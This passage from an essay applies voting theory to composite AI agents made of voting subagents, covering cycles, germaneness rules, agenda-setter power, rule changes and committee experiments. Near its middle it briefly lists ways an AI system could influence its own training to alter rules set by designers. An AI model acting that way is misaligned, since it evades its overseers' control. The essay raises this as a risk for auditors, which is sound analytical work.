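Letting the subagents vote on the division does not solve the problem. The table gives the squared distances for three divisions.

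| Issues | Outcome | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money; time | (1,1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Money plus time; money minus time | (2.5,2.5) | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Twice money plus time; twice time minus money | (2.4,1.2) | 7.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

B and C will vote to replace money and time with the total and the difference. A and B will then vote for the division in the last row, and A and C will vote to return to money and time. Feld and Grofman note that with three voters the set of possible outcomes always contains such cycles. The germaneness rule therefore makes the agent stable only if something other than a majority vote determines the issues.

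### Issues that depend on each other

Suppose the designer makes the total and money the two issues, and time gets whatever is left. These axes are not at right angles, and the subagents' preferences are no longer separable. B wants 4 units of money if the total is 5, but only 2.5 if the total is 2, because it also wants some time.

The order of the votes now matters. If the subagents decide the total first, they will then split it equally, because the median ideal difference is 0. Subagents that foresee this will choose among outcomes with equal amounts of money and time. A wants a total of 0, while B and C want 5, so the agent ends up at (2.5, 2.5).

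If they decide money first, the later vote on the total determines the amount of time, which will be 1 whatever they choose for money. They therefore choose the median amount of money, which is also 1, and the agent ends up at (1,1). If either issue can come up at any time, (1,1) is the only structure-induced equilibrium. It is the only outcome where time is 1 and the two amounts are equal.

De Donder and colleagues compare these two ways of voting in general, and call the result of votes in a fixed order a Stackelberg equilibrium. They identify conditions under which the median voter decides both votes and gets its favourite outcome in either order. Voters must differ in only one characteristic, such as how much they value public spending, and those with more of it must want more of both goods. More of one good must also make the other more valuable, and some further technical conditions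 must hold.

De Donder and colleagues also argued in their 2010 version that the order makes no difference if voters' preferences have the same shape and differ only in their ideal points. The votes on the total and money are a counterexample, since A, B and C all prefer outcomes closer to their ideal points. The argument relies on a change of variables that makes the preferences separable, but this also changes the issues that the voters decide. The introduction to the 2012 revision no longer lists this result.

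Voting on issues in a fixed order can be useful when there are several equilibria. In one example with five voters and three equilibria, voting in sequence leads to the same equilibrium in either order.

### Foresight and yes-or-no issues

When voters decide yes-or-no issues in a fixed order, looking ahead to later votes can change the result. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) gives an example in which three residents decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court.

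| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Court only | Pool only | Neither |
| 2 | Pool only | Both | Court only | Neither |
| 3 | Court only | Neither | Pool only | Both |

If the residents vote on the pool first and do not look ahead, Residents 1 and 2 approve it. Residents 2 and 3 then reject the court because they prefer the pool alone to having both, so the residents get only a pool.

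If resident 1 looks ahead, it sees that approving the pool leads to this result. Rejecting the pool would lead to the court alone, since all three prefer that to nothing. Resident 1 would like the pool whether or not there is a court, but votes against it to get the court. Resident 3 also votes against the pool, so the residents get only the court. If they vote on the court first and look ahead, they get only the pool, because residents 2 and 3 reject the court to avoid getting both.

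The results can be much worse with more issues. Xia and colleagues prove that with ten yes-or-no issues and at least 201 voters who look ahead, all the voters may prefer 969 of the other 1,023 combinations to the one that wins. For some preferences, every order of voting on the issues leads to a combination near the bottom of everybody's ranking. The proof needs many voters, so it does not show that an agent with three or five subagents could do this badly. Separable preferences rule out some of these failures.

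### Guessing how the other votes will go

The subagents may not be able to predict later votes exactly. In *Voting One Issue at a Time*, Enelow and Hinich (1983) study risk-averse voters who are uncertain how later issues will turn out. They show that such voters can replace the range of possible outcomes with its average. Preferences on the current issue are then single-peaked, and an equilibrium exists.

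For instance, suppose B must vote on money and thinks the total is equally likely to be 2 or 5. If its loss is the squared distance from its ideal point, it will vote as if the total were certain to be 3.5, and will want 3.25 units of money.

Wrong forecasts can lead to an outcome that nobody expected. Suppose A, B and C vote on money and the total at the same time. If they expect a total of 5, they will choose 2.5 units of money. If they also expect 2.5 units of money when they vote on the total, they will choose a total of 3.5. The outcome is (2.5,1), and the total is not the 5 they expected when they voted on money. The only forecasts that come true are a total of 2 and 1 unit of money, which give (1,1). The economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay studied structure-induced equilibria with correct forecasts of this kind in 1981.

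Epple and Kadane (1990), in *Sequential Voting with Endogenous Voter Forecasts*, derived the forecasts within the model instead of assuming them. Voters in the model may not know one another's preferences, and events between votes may change what they want.

Even when voters decide all the issues at once, they must still guess how the other issues will go. Ahn and Oliveros (2012), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that a vote on one issue matters only when it decides that issue. A voter should therefore ask how the other issues are likely to go in that case, which may differ from how they usually go. For example, if the other voters are evenly split on the pool, that may hint at how they will vote on the court.

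*A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* reports a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio, which found that much of the public had non-separable preferences on a wide range of issues. A designer should not assume that subagents' preferences are separable just because the issues have separate names.

### A winning combination that nobody chose

Separate votes can produce a combination that no voter supports. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes voters who vote yes (Y) or no (N) on three proposals. The following example, adapted from that paper, has 13 voters.

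| Combination | YYY | NYN | NNY | YYN | YNY | YNN | NNN | NYY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first proposal fails seven to six and the other two pass seven to six, so the result is NYY, the only combination that nobody voted for.

Brams and colleagues found a real case in the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in 1990. Those propositions allow about 268 million combinations, so it is not very surprising that no voter chose the combination that won in the county. The votes on three related environmental bond issues are a better example. The county's voters approved the first and third and rejected the second, but fewer than 6 percent voted that way, while 26 percent voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

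A combination that nobody chose may still be a compromise that most voters like second best, just as (1,1) is nobody's ideal point. Separate votes can't show whether it is, because they don't record what voters think of whole combinations.

Brams and colleagues also show that Condorcet's cycle is a case of the same paradox. Suppose the subagents in Condorcet's table answer three questions: whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A. Subagent 1 answers YYN, subagent 2 answers NYY, and subagent 3 answers YNY. A majority answers yes to each question, which produces a cycle, although no subagent with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three. Comparing options two at a time therefore divides one decision into several issues.

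### A stable outcome that is worse for everyone

Even with separable preferences, a one-issue rule can keep an agent at an outcome that every subagent wants to leave. Suppose three new subagents, D, E and F, decide how much to spend on three projects. Their ideal points are D = (1,0,0), E = (0,1,0) and F = (0,0,1), so each wants one unit for its own project and nothing for the others. For each project, two of the three ideal amounts are 0, so the issue-by-issue median is (0,0,0) and no proposal to fund a single project can win.

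The squared distance from (0,0,0) to each ideal point is 1. If the agent instead spent a third of a unit on each project, the squared distance would be (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 2/3. All three subagents prefer (1/3,1/3,1/3), but the germaneness rule forbids anyone to propose it. An agent that maximised the sum of its subagents' utilities would never choose (0,0,0).

*Negotiable Votes* (Grandi, Grossi and Turrini, 2019) gives a yes-or-no version. Three voters each want the group to accept a different proposal and don't care about the other two. Each votes for their own proposal and against the others, so the majority rejects all three. Accepting all three would have satisfied everyone.

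When an odd number of voters have separable preferences, this problem can arise only with three or more issues. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove that with two yes-or-no proposals and an odd number of voters, majority voting never selects a Pareto-dominated outcome. In every other case, no method that treats all voters alike and decides each proposal separately can rule out such an outcome.

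Under a mild condition, *Pareto efficiency in multiple referendum* identifies the largest set of separable preferences for which issue-by-issue majority voting never produces a dominated outcome. As issues are added, this set becomes a negligible share of all the separable preferences considered. Benoît and Kornhauser (2010), in *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, similarly find that electing an assembly one seat at a time avoids dominated results only under extreme conditions.

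Grandi and colleagues propose letting voters negotiate before the vote and pay others to change their votes. They show that this can remove outcomes in which honest voting leaves everybody worse off. Such deals would let D, E and F avoid (0,0,0), but they would also let B and C trade votes to move from (1,1) to (1.5,1.5), so the outcome for A, B and C would no longer be stable.

### How unanimous packages bring the cycle back

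A more cautious designer might keep the germaneness rule but let the agent change several issues at once if every subagent agrees. D, E and F can then form a cycle, even though a unanimous change cannot make any subagent worse off. The table shows the squared distances.

| Outcome | From D | From E | From F | In favour of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0), the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
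| (1/3,1/3,1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | D, E and F |
| (0,1/3,1/3) | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 | E and F |
| (0,0,1/3) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.44 | D and F |
| (0,0,0) again | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | D and E |

All three agree to the package, which takes the agent to (1/3,1/3,1/3). Somebody then proposes cutting D's project to 0. The rules allow this because it changes only one issue, and E and F vote for it because neither wants to spend anything on D's project. D and F then cut E's project, and D and E cut F's. The agent is back at (0,0,0), where all three will vote for the package again.

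A trader can charge for each of these votes. If the subagents value one unit of money as much as one unit of distance, they will pay up to about 0.18 for the package and another 0.18 for the three cuts together. The trader therefore gets almost 0.36 per round.

This cycle requires both rules, which together let the subagents leave (0,0,0) by unanimous agreement and return by majority vote. On their own, one-issue votes can only move each amount towards its median of 0, and unanimous changes always bring all three subagents closer to their ideal points.

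The designer can fix this by closing the package to amendment. Once the subagents adopt a package, they may replace it only with another package they adopt unanimously. The cut to D's project would then need D's vote, and D would vote against it. The agent stays at (1/3,1/3,1/3), because no change from there is better for all three. More generally, the agent can never return to an earlier outcome after it adopts a package, since every later change must bring all the subagents closer to their ideal points.

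This protection has to be permanent. If the package expired after a year, the three cuts would follow and the subagents would pay for a new package, so the trader would only have to wait longer between rounds. But a permanent package gives every subagent a veto, so if the subagents' ideal points later change, one of them can keep the agent at an outcome that the other two want to leave.

### The power of a bad fallback

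Closing the package also gives power to whoever drafts it. Instead of an equal split, D could propose (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). D's squared distance would fall from 1 to 0.29, while E's and F's would fall only to 0.97. E and F would still accept if the only alternative was (0, 0, 0).

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) analyses this kind of power on a single issue. In its model, an agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters must accept or reject as it stands. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The setter knows the voters' preferences and wants to spend as much as possible. Only the setter may make proposals, so voters who want a smaller budget cannot propose one.

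Suppose three subagents want to spend 4, 6 and 10 units, and each prefers amounts closer to its ideal. The setter does not vote, and a subagent that is indifferent votes yes. If the fallback is 0, the subagent that wants 6 will accept anything up to 12, because 12 is as far from 6 as 0 is. The subagent that wants 10 will accept anything up to 20. The setter therefore proposes 12 and wins by two votes to one.

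| Fallback | Result | Excess over the median of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

When the fallback is below the median, lowering it by one unit raises the final budget by one unit. If the fallback is 8, the setter cannot get a majority for a larger budget, so it makes no proposal and the fallback stands. With a fallback of 0, all three subagents would rather spend 10 than 12, but the setter has no reason to propose 10.

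Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on the new one. Yet if a new bridge is worth building, ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that its best size does not depend on the old one's condition.

They suggested Oregon's school districts as a test of the model. Each district's fallback budget depended on its spending in 1916, which varied widely across districts and which school boards could no longer change. If the model is right, districts with a low fallback should spend more than otherwise similar districts. If voters get the budget the median voter prefers, the fallback should make no difference.

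The model also casts doubt on zero-base budgeting, under which a programme loses its funding unless legislators approve it again. Romer and Rosenthal warn that this rule, though meant to cut waste, can strengthen an agency that controls the proposals, because legislators may accept a bloated budget to save a programme they need. A designer takes the same risk by barring an agent from spending anything until its subagents approve a proposal.

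Using the last result as the next fallback does not solve the problem either. Once the budget is 12, two of the three subagents want to cut it to 6, but the setter will never propose a cut. If any subagent could make proposals, those two would vote to return the budget to 6.

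## Keeping the rules from being voted away

At (1,1), subagents B and C are each 3 units from their ideal points. Without the germaneness rule, their two-to-one majority could move the agent to (2.5,2.5), which is only 2.12 units from each of those points. If the subagents may vote on the rules as well as on money and time, B and C will vote to drop the rule that ended the cycle.

### Riker's objection

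The political scientist William Riker raised this problem a year after Shepsle published his theory, in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). He agreed that majorities rarely reach a stable outcome, and that political scientists should therefore study institutions. But he called institutions "congealed tastes", meaning preferences about outcomes that have hardened into rules. People who keep losing under one set of rules will try to replace it. The blog post *Egypt and social choice* (2011) quotes his conclusion that rules are "just more alternatives in the policy space".

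Each rule leads to some outcome. A subagent that can foresee those outcomes, and cares about nothing else, will rank the rules in the same order as their outcomes. Any majority that prefers one outcome to another will therefore prefer the rule that leads to the preferred outcome. So if majority preferences over the outcomes form a cycle, majority preferences over the rules will form one too.

Suppose the status quo is (2,2), and A, B and C must choose a rule for their next decision. The germaneness rule would lead to (1,1). A rule requiring equal money and time would lead to (2.5,2.5), because B and C both like that point best among the outcomes with equal amounts. A third rule would let B make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and B would propose about (2.7,0.7), which A slightly prefers to (2,2). The table gives the squared distances.

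| Rule | Outcome | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issue at a time | (1,1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal amounts of money and time | (2.5,2.5) | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One final offer from B | (2.7,0.7) | 7.8 | 1.8 | 13.8 |

B and C vote to replace the germaneness rule with equal amounts. A and B then vote to let B make an offer instead, and A and C vote to return to the germaneness rule. If each subagent again values one unit of money as much as one unit of distance, a trader can charge up to 2.34 units for a round of rule changes. That is twice what the trader would earn from the cycle through (2,2), (2,1) and (1,1), and the agent has not yet made its decision. Like the simplest money pumps, this one assumes that the subagents don't foresee the next vote.

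Riker thought that instability in rules would probably take longer to show than instability in preferences. That is somewhat reassuring about legislatures, where changing the rules can take years, but less so about a program that could hold thousands of votes on its rules in a second.

Some choices among rules do not cycle, however. If the designer allowed only the first two rules in the table, B and C would choose equal amounts and no later vote would reverse this. An agent without a core can therefore have a stable rule if the list of permitted rules is short and the designer has checked it for cycles, though that rule may not be the one the designer wanted.

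### Making rules harder to change than outcomes

Shepsle and Weingast replied to Riker in 1981. Shepsle then named the two kinds of stability in *Institutional Equilibrium and Equilibrium Institutions* (1983). The outcome (1,1) is an institutional equilibrium because it is stable while the germaneness rule applies. The rule itself is an equilibrium institution only if the subagents that could replace it choose not to. The replies to Riker all give reasons why subagents might keep a rule even when a majority dislikes its outcome.

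One reason the rules may last is that changing them may require more than a simple majority. With three subagents, the only higher threshold is unanimity. Requiring unanimity stops the cycle in the table, because each change of rule makes one subagent worse off and that subagent will vote against it. Whichever rule comes first will therefore stay.

A threshold this high can be too rigid. Shepsle (2016) writes in *The Rules of the Game* that the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, had put the country in a "unanimity strait-jacket". Many delegates to the convention of 1787 wanted an easier way to make amendments, and the country ended up replacing the Articles.

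Allowing a unanimous vote to suspend the germaneness rule can also bring back a cycle. D, E and F could suspend the rule, fund their three projects together again, and then cut them one at a time. To prevent this, anything they adopted during a suspension would need the same protection from one-issue amendments as other unanimous packages.

Another reply is that a majority may punish members who try to change the rules and fail. Suppose B would gain 0.88 units from a change and thinks it has an even chance of passing. A penalty for failure of more than 0.88 will deter B from proposing it. If B thinks the chance is 90 percent, the penalty has to exceed 7.9, and if B is certain of winning, no penalty for failure will deter it. In Riker's cycle every proposed change has majority support, so punishment deters only subagents that are unsure how the others will vote.

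A clear fallback may also protect a rule. Suppose the subagents must repeal the germaneness rule before they can adopt another, and that between repeal and adoption a hostile agenda setter can take the agent to (−5.1,1.1). All three prefer (1,1) to this, so they have a reason to vote against repeal. But they will vote for repeal if they are sure that B and C can adopt the equal-amounts rule immediately afterwards. A bad fallback deters them only if they expect it to last for a while, and in that case it also gives power to whoever drafts the replacement.

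### Uncertainty about who gains

The most convincing reply is that subagents may not know whether a new rule will help them, because it will affect every decision made under it, whereas a vote on money affects only one. Shepsle uses this to explain why the US Senate so rarely made it easier to end filibusters, in which senators delay a vote by prolonging debate. A senator in the majority today might need the filibuster later, on an issue that matters more. Senators changed the threshold for ending debate in 1917 and 1975, but many attempts in between failed.

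The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that uncertainty can block even a change that would benefit most members. Suppose five subagents vote on a new rule. Two know they will gain 2 units each. Of the other three, one will gain 2 units and two will lose 1.5 each, but nobody knows which. Each of the three expects to lose a third of a unit on average, so the rule fails by three votes to two. If it had passed, three subagents would have gained, and the net gain across all five would have been 3 units.

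A, B and C have no such doubts in the example above, because they know one another's ideal points and are choosing a rule for a single decision. A designer could create some uncertainty by delaying every rule change until the agent faces decisions that the subagents cannot yet foresee. This would protect bad rules as well as good ones, and it would fail if one subagent, such as C, could expect to lose under the current rule whatever the issue.

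### Rules that a majority can set aside

Uncertainty about future issues does not stop a majority from breaking a rule once, for an issue it already knows about. Suppose the germaneness rule stays in force but a simple majority may suspend it. Starting from (1,1), B and C can suspend the rule, adopt (2.5,2.5) and restore the rule, winning each vote two to one.

The same method works from any outcome. Because this agent has no core, some majority always prefers an alternative, and that majority can vote first to allow the alternative to be proposed and then to adopt it. If any subagent may propose suspending the rule and suspension carries no penalty, the agent is no more stable than it would be without the rule.

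Restricting who can bring a suspension to a vote can protect rules from an ordinary majority. In the US House of Representatives, a simple majority can replace the standing rules for one bill, but only through a special rule that the Committee on Rules brings to the floor. Other members need a two-thirds majority to suspend the rules.

A simple majority can get around a rule that requires a larger majority if it can decide how to interpret that rule. In 1975 the Senate's rules required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a rule change. Senator James Pearson, who wanted to weaken the filibuster, moved to end the debate immediately by a simple majority. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, objected that the rules forbade this. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller put the objection to a vote, and a simple majority set it aside. The Senate later reversed that decision and agreed on a compromise,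 but in 2013 a majority used a similar method to end filibusters of most nominations.

Thomas Reed, the Speaker of the House, had gone further in 1890. The Democratic minority was blocking business by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, which left the House without a quorum, the number of members needed for a valid vote. Reed ordered the doors locked and counted the silent members as present. No standing rule allowed this, but a majority of those voting dismissed an appeal against his ruling, and two weeks later the House adopted the practice as a rule. Shepsle concludes from such cases that institutions are "constraints except when decisive coalitions decide they are not".

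A designer has to protect both the rule and the decision about what counts as breaking it. If A, B and C vote on whether a move from (1,1) to (1.5,1.5) changes one issue or two, B and C can outvote A and declare that money and time are one issue. A fixed test in the agent's code that rejects any proposal to change more than one number would prevent this because it leaves them nothing to interpret.

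### Deals across issues

Subagents can also trade votes to get around the germaneness rule without changing or breaking it. The deal between B and C to leave (1,1) failed only because C could not trust B to keep its promise. With enforceable contracts, a majority could move from (1,1) to any package it prefers through a series of one-issue votes.

Such deals don't produce a stable outcome. Kadane showed that only the issue-by-issue median can beat every other outcome, so if a deal can defeat the median, some other majority can replace the deal's result.

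Suppose B and C sign a contract to move the agent from (1,1) to (2,2) in two steps. A and B then vote to cut time to 1, and A and C vote to cut money to 1. These two votes need no contract because each changes only one issue and everyone in the majority gains. The agent is now back at (1,1), where B and C can sign another contract, so one contract per round is enough to bring back the original cycle.

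B and C could avoid this by also promising never to leave (2,2). They would then control every later vote, and A would have no influence. But A can anticipate this and offer B or C something better before they sign. For instance, A and B both prefer (2,1) to (2,2), while A and C both prefer (1,1) to (2,1). Permanent contracts stop the agent from cycling once a pair has signed, but the outcome then depends on which pair signs first.

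Shepsle and Weingast argued that a standing rule can take less work than enforceable contracts. To trade votes, members have to find partners, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps their promises, often in votes held at different times. They have to do this for every deal, whereas a standing rule can cover many decisions once members have agreed to it.

This is a good reason for members to want some rule, but B and C may still do better with a contract on a particular day. A rule may also save less effort over contracts in a program than in a legislature, since code can carry out an agreed series of votes automatically. That makes it more important to ban binding promises. Keeping the subagents from communicating across issues is a stricter precaution, which researchers have tested in laboratory committees.

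### Rules that an outside designer enforces

All these protections depend on somebody enforcing them. *Rational Choice Institutionalism* (Shepsle 2005) distinguishes two views of the rules. In one, the rules come from outside and the players can only choose among the moves that the rules allow. Shepsle's 1979 theory took this view. It left open where the rules came from and how long they would last, and it assumed that everybody would obey them.

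That assumption is more realistic for a program than for a legislature. If the software accepts only proposals that change one number, B and C cannot submit (1.5,1.5), even if both prefer it. Riker's objection does not apply because the subagents have no vote on the rules. The designers may still disagree, and if they choose the rules by majority vote, their choices may cycle.

The subagents must also be unable to influence the designers or the code. *Coalitional agency*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, lists several ways an AI system might affect its own training. It could select or create the data, choose how to explore to influence how training changes it, or persuade people to train it differently. If the composite agent can take such actions, a majority of its subagents may be able to use them to change a rule they have no formal power to change. An auditor should therefore check what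 the agent can do to its own code and training as well as what its subagents may vote on.

### Rules that the subagents keep themselves

In the other view Shepsle describes, the players provide the rules themselves. He recalls childhood baseball games beside a creek. When the ball rolled into the water, a runner could normally advance only one extra base. But the child who had brought the bat and ball might insist on counting it as a home run, and the others would accept this to keep playing. Similarly, if an agent cannot act without one particular subagent, that subagent could demand rules that suit it.

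The political scientist Randall Calvert developed this view in 1995. He described an institution as a pattern of behaviour in a repeated situation, rather than a separate thing that forces people to behave. The pattern lasts because nearly everyone does better by following it as long as nearly everyone else does. A subagent might therefore give up a gain today because breaking the rule would change how the others vote tomorrow.

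Suppose B and C are tempted to break the germaneness rule because moving to (2.5,2.5) would bring each of them 0.88 units closer to its ideal point. Suppose also that breaking the rule once would end it permanently, and that a hostile agenda setter would then keep the agent at (3.9,3.9), (5.2,−1.5) and (−5.1,1.1) equally often. C's average distance from its ideal point would be 5.52 instead of 3, an average loss of 2.52 units per later decision.

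If C gives each decision a fraction w of the weight it gives the one before, these later losses are worth 2.52 × w/(1−w) today. They outweigh the gain of 0.88 if w is more than about 0.26. B would lose only 1.92 units per decision, so w must be more than about 0.31 for its losses to outweigh its gain. Since breaking the rule takes both votes, either can keep the rule by voting no.

The result is different if losing the rule would only bring back the small cycle through (2,2), (2,1) and (1,1). Over that cycle, B's average distance from its ideal point is 2.41 and C's is 2.80. Both are better off than at (1,1), so neither has a reason to keep the rule, however much it cares about the future. A trader who charged the highest possible fees would raise C's average cost from 2.80 to 3.19, which would give C a reason to keep the rule. Repeated voting protects the germaneness rule only if a subagent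 whose vote is needed to break it expects to be worse off without it.

A rule that lasts because of such expectations can also fail when circumstances change. Shepsle gives the example of a housing bubble bursting, which changes what voters want and therefore who sits in the legislature. In a composite agent, further training could move the subagents' ideal points and leave a majority with nothing to lose from breaking the rule.

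The other subagents must also be willing to carry out the punishment. When the two chambers of the US Congress pass different versions of a bill, the committee that negotiates a compromise is supposed to stay within the range between them. Members can object if it goes further, but a successful objection puts the whole bill at risk, so majorities tolerate small violations. For the same reason, A might not give up the germaneness rule entirely over a small breach, and B and C would know this.

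### Trusting one's later selves

If an agent learns, its later versions must also keep promises made by earlier ones. Ngo's essay treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another and discusses what could make their agreements binding without outside enforcement. A later, more intelligent version may see that an earlier one was badly mistaken, and that keeping its promise would mean giving up a great deal. When the earlier version made the agreement, it usually could not have predicted whether its successor would keep it.

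Ngo's tentative answer is an argument from symmetry. An agent that breaks its past selves' promises has little reason to expect its future selves to keep the promises it makes. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping promises, because each version benefits from being able to trust the next. Keeping old promises may also become easier as an agent becomes more capable and gains resources.

This resembles Calvert's account, with successive versions of one agent in place of members of a group, and it has a similar weakness. If an agent knows which version will be its last, that version doesn't need a successor's trust and can break its promises. The version before it can foresee this and may lose its own reason to keep promises, and so on back to the first version. Not knowing when the end will come would help, as it did against the agenda setter who exploited a known deadline.

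The appeal to symmetry is also less convincing between subagents than between versions. Each version of an agent will have successors of its own, but A, B and C are not in the same position, since at (1,1) A is much closer to its ideal point than B and C are to theirs. B and C may reasonably ask why they should keep a promise that mainly benefits A. Ngo calls these ideas speculative and has not shown that agents would settle on keeping their promises.

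Ngo also worries that an agent will work badly if every subagent has a say in every decision. One remedy in the essay is to set clear boundaries between the subagents' responsibilities, much like Shepsle's jurisdictions. Another is to reorganise the subagents from time to time, but they may not trust whoever reorganises them from above to serve their interests. If they vote on the reorganisation instead, Riker's objection applies again, because each set of boundaries leads to different outcomes. Ngo suggests that subagents might trust a procedure that resolves inconsistencies locally, a few at a time, but has not worked out the details.

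## What committee experiments and legislatures show

The chaos theorem shows that a chain of majority votes can take an agent without a core to any outcome, but not whether voters will follow such a chain when nobody is steering them. Experimenters can test this on real committees by using money to give the members ideal points. Each member gets a private chart of what every outcome would pay them, and receives the amount listed for the outcome the committee chooses.

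### Committees with and without a core

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, ran the best-known test, with 65 committees of five people. As Palfrey (2014) describes in *Experiments in Political Economy*, each committee chose a point from a fine grid on a blackboard, starting from a status quo that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose another point, which became the new status quo if a majority voted for it. Members could keep making proposals until a majority voted to adjourn.

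In 40 of the committees, the members' ideal points gave a core at (39,68). Fiorina and Plott varied the stakes and whether the members could discuss proposals. The table uses averages that Wilson (1982) calculated in *Institutional Effects on Committee Behavior*, and each row covers ten committees.

| Stakes | Discussion | Average outcome | Average distance from the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Allowed | (37,68) | 4.70 |
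| High | Banned | (38,69) | 5.76 |
| Low | Allowed | (47,72) | 14.25 |
| Low | Banned | (36,70) | 12.30 |

Only seven of the 40 committees ended exactly at the core, but those with high stakes came close on average. Discussion made little difference. Ten more committees had a core at (61,69), and three of them chose it exactly.

For the last 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one ideal point a short distance, which left no core. The outcomes still clustered, with less than half the variance of the low-stakes committees that had a core. This counts against the view that losing the core produces chaos in practice, but it doesn't support structure-induced equilibrium, because any member could propose any point.

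The outcomes still depended on when the meeting stopped. In 17 of the 40 committees with a core at (39,68), some proposal defeated at least five others but was not the final choice. If the meeting had ended as soon as a proposal won five times, and everybody had voted the same way up to then, all 17 would have chosen a different proposal.

These committees each made one decision, whereas a composite agent may make thousands. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reports an experiment that used two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had each committee decide repeatedly. Outcomes drifted away from the core over time, and committees without a core behaved no differently from those with one. These results count against both the core and chaos as predictions.

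### Cycling within limits

Fiorina and Plott suspected that some unknown theory would explain the clustering. In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) proposed the uncovered set as the explanation. This set contains the outcomes that can beat any other in at most two votes. McKelvey had pointed out in 1986 that one could find it by checking a fine grid of outcomes point by point, but few researchers then had enough computing power. Bianco and colleagues did this with faster computers and found that 12 of the 15 committees without a core had chosen an outcome in the uncovered set.

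They then ran 103 sessions of their own, which *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) summarises. Members took turns proposing in random order, and a majority could end the meeting after any vote. Some committees had five members and others 35. The two arrangements of five ideal points differed in only one point, but this made the uncovered set much smaller in one arrangement than in the other.

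| Committee | Sessions | In the uncovered set | In it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The large uncovered set contained 64 percent of the outcomes that were not Pareto-dominated, and the small one contained 18 percent. If the committees had picked among those outcomes at random, about 18 of the 28 sessions with the large set and 5 of the 28 with the small set would have ended in the uncovered set. The actual numbers were 28 and 17. Every session began at a Pareto-dominated outcome, but only two of the 103 ended at one.

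These results fit Tullock's old guess that cycles stay within a small region, but they do not show that committees reach an equilibrium. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* that outcomes in the uncovered set were not necessarily stable, because majorities still wanted to leave them. Palfrey notes that when there is no core, the uncovered set is often so large that it predicts little. For subagents A, B and C, the uncovered set is nearly the whole triangle.

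A random draw also decided who could propose in these experiments, so nobody could lead the committee along a path like the one to (−5.1,1.1). An auditor can therefore use the experiments to judge how a composite agent might behave when left alone, but not how it might behave when a trader chooses the proposals to run a money pump.

### Fairness and small gains

Committee members may also settle on an outcome because it seems fair. Palfrey describes a 1984 experiment in which Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave three-member committees a core that differed from the outcome that paid everyone reasonably well. Eight of ten committees chose the fair outcome and two chose the core. CCCP, a political science centre in Cologne, describes a 2021 experiment that varied the fairness of the available outcomes while keeping the uncovered set the same. It was designed to test whether concern for others,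 as well as strategic voting, explains why majority decisions are so predictable.

Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein had a different explanation for Eavey and Miller's result. They assumed that members ignore gains below some threshold, and estimated the threshold from their own experiment. When they applied it to Eavey and Miller's committees, only two outcomes were stable, the core and the fair one. So a preference for fairness may not be necessary to explain the result.

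The two explanations have different consequences when the stakes rise. If fairness keeps a committee's choice stable, it may still do so when more money is involved. If members are ignoring small gains, multiplying every payment by ten makes many of those gains worth voting for, so fewer outcomes remain stable. Fiorina and Plott's high-stakes committees came closer to the core, which fits the second explanation. Subagents in a program can compare two numbers exactly, so unless the designer builds in a threshold, they have neither fairness nor a tendency to ignore small gains to keep their choices stable.

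### Changing the rules in the laboratory

In 1984, McKelvey and the political scientist Peter Ordeshook tested a germaneness rule that let committees change only one issue at a time. The outcomes still clustered around the core. Palfrey takes this result, along with the small effect of banning discussion, as a sign that committees tend toward the core under many procedures.

It is weak evidence about structure, however, because no proposal, whether on one issue or several, can defeat a core outcome. The core is therefore an equilibrium with or without the one-issue rule. Open discussion also complicates the test, because members who can talk may agree on a package and pass it in pieces, as B and C might from (1,1). A sharper test would use a committee in which a majority prefers some package of changes to the issue-by-issue median.

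Experiments that give one member special powers are more informative. In 1982 Roger Kormendi and Plott gave a single convenor the right to block proposals, using preferences that had a core. In theory, this makes every point on the line from the old core to the convenor's ideal point stable, because any move the convenor prefers takes the outcome further from the old core, and a majority opposes it. With each of the two convenors they tried, the outcomes lay close to the predicted line, so the structure clearly changed the result.

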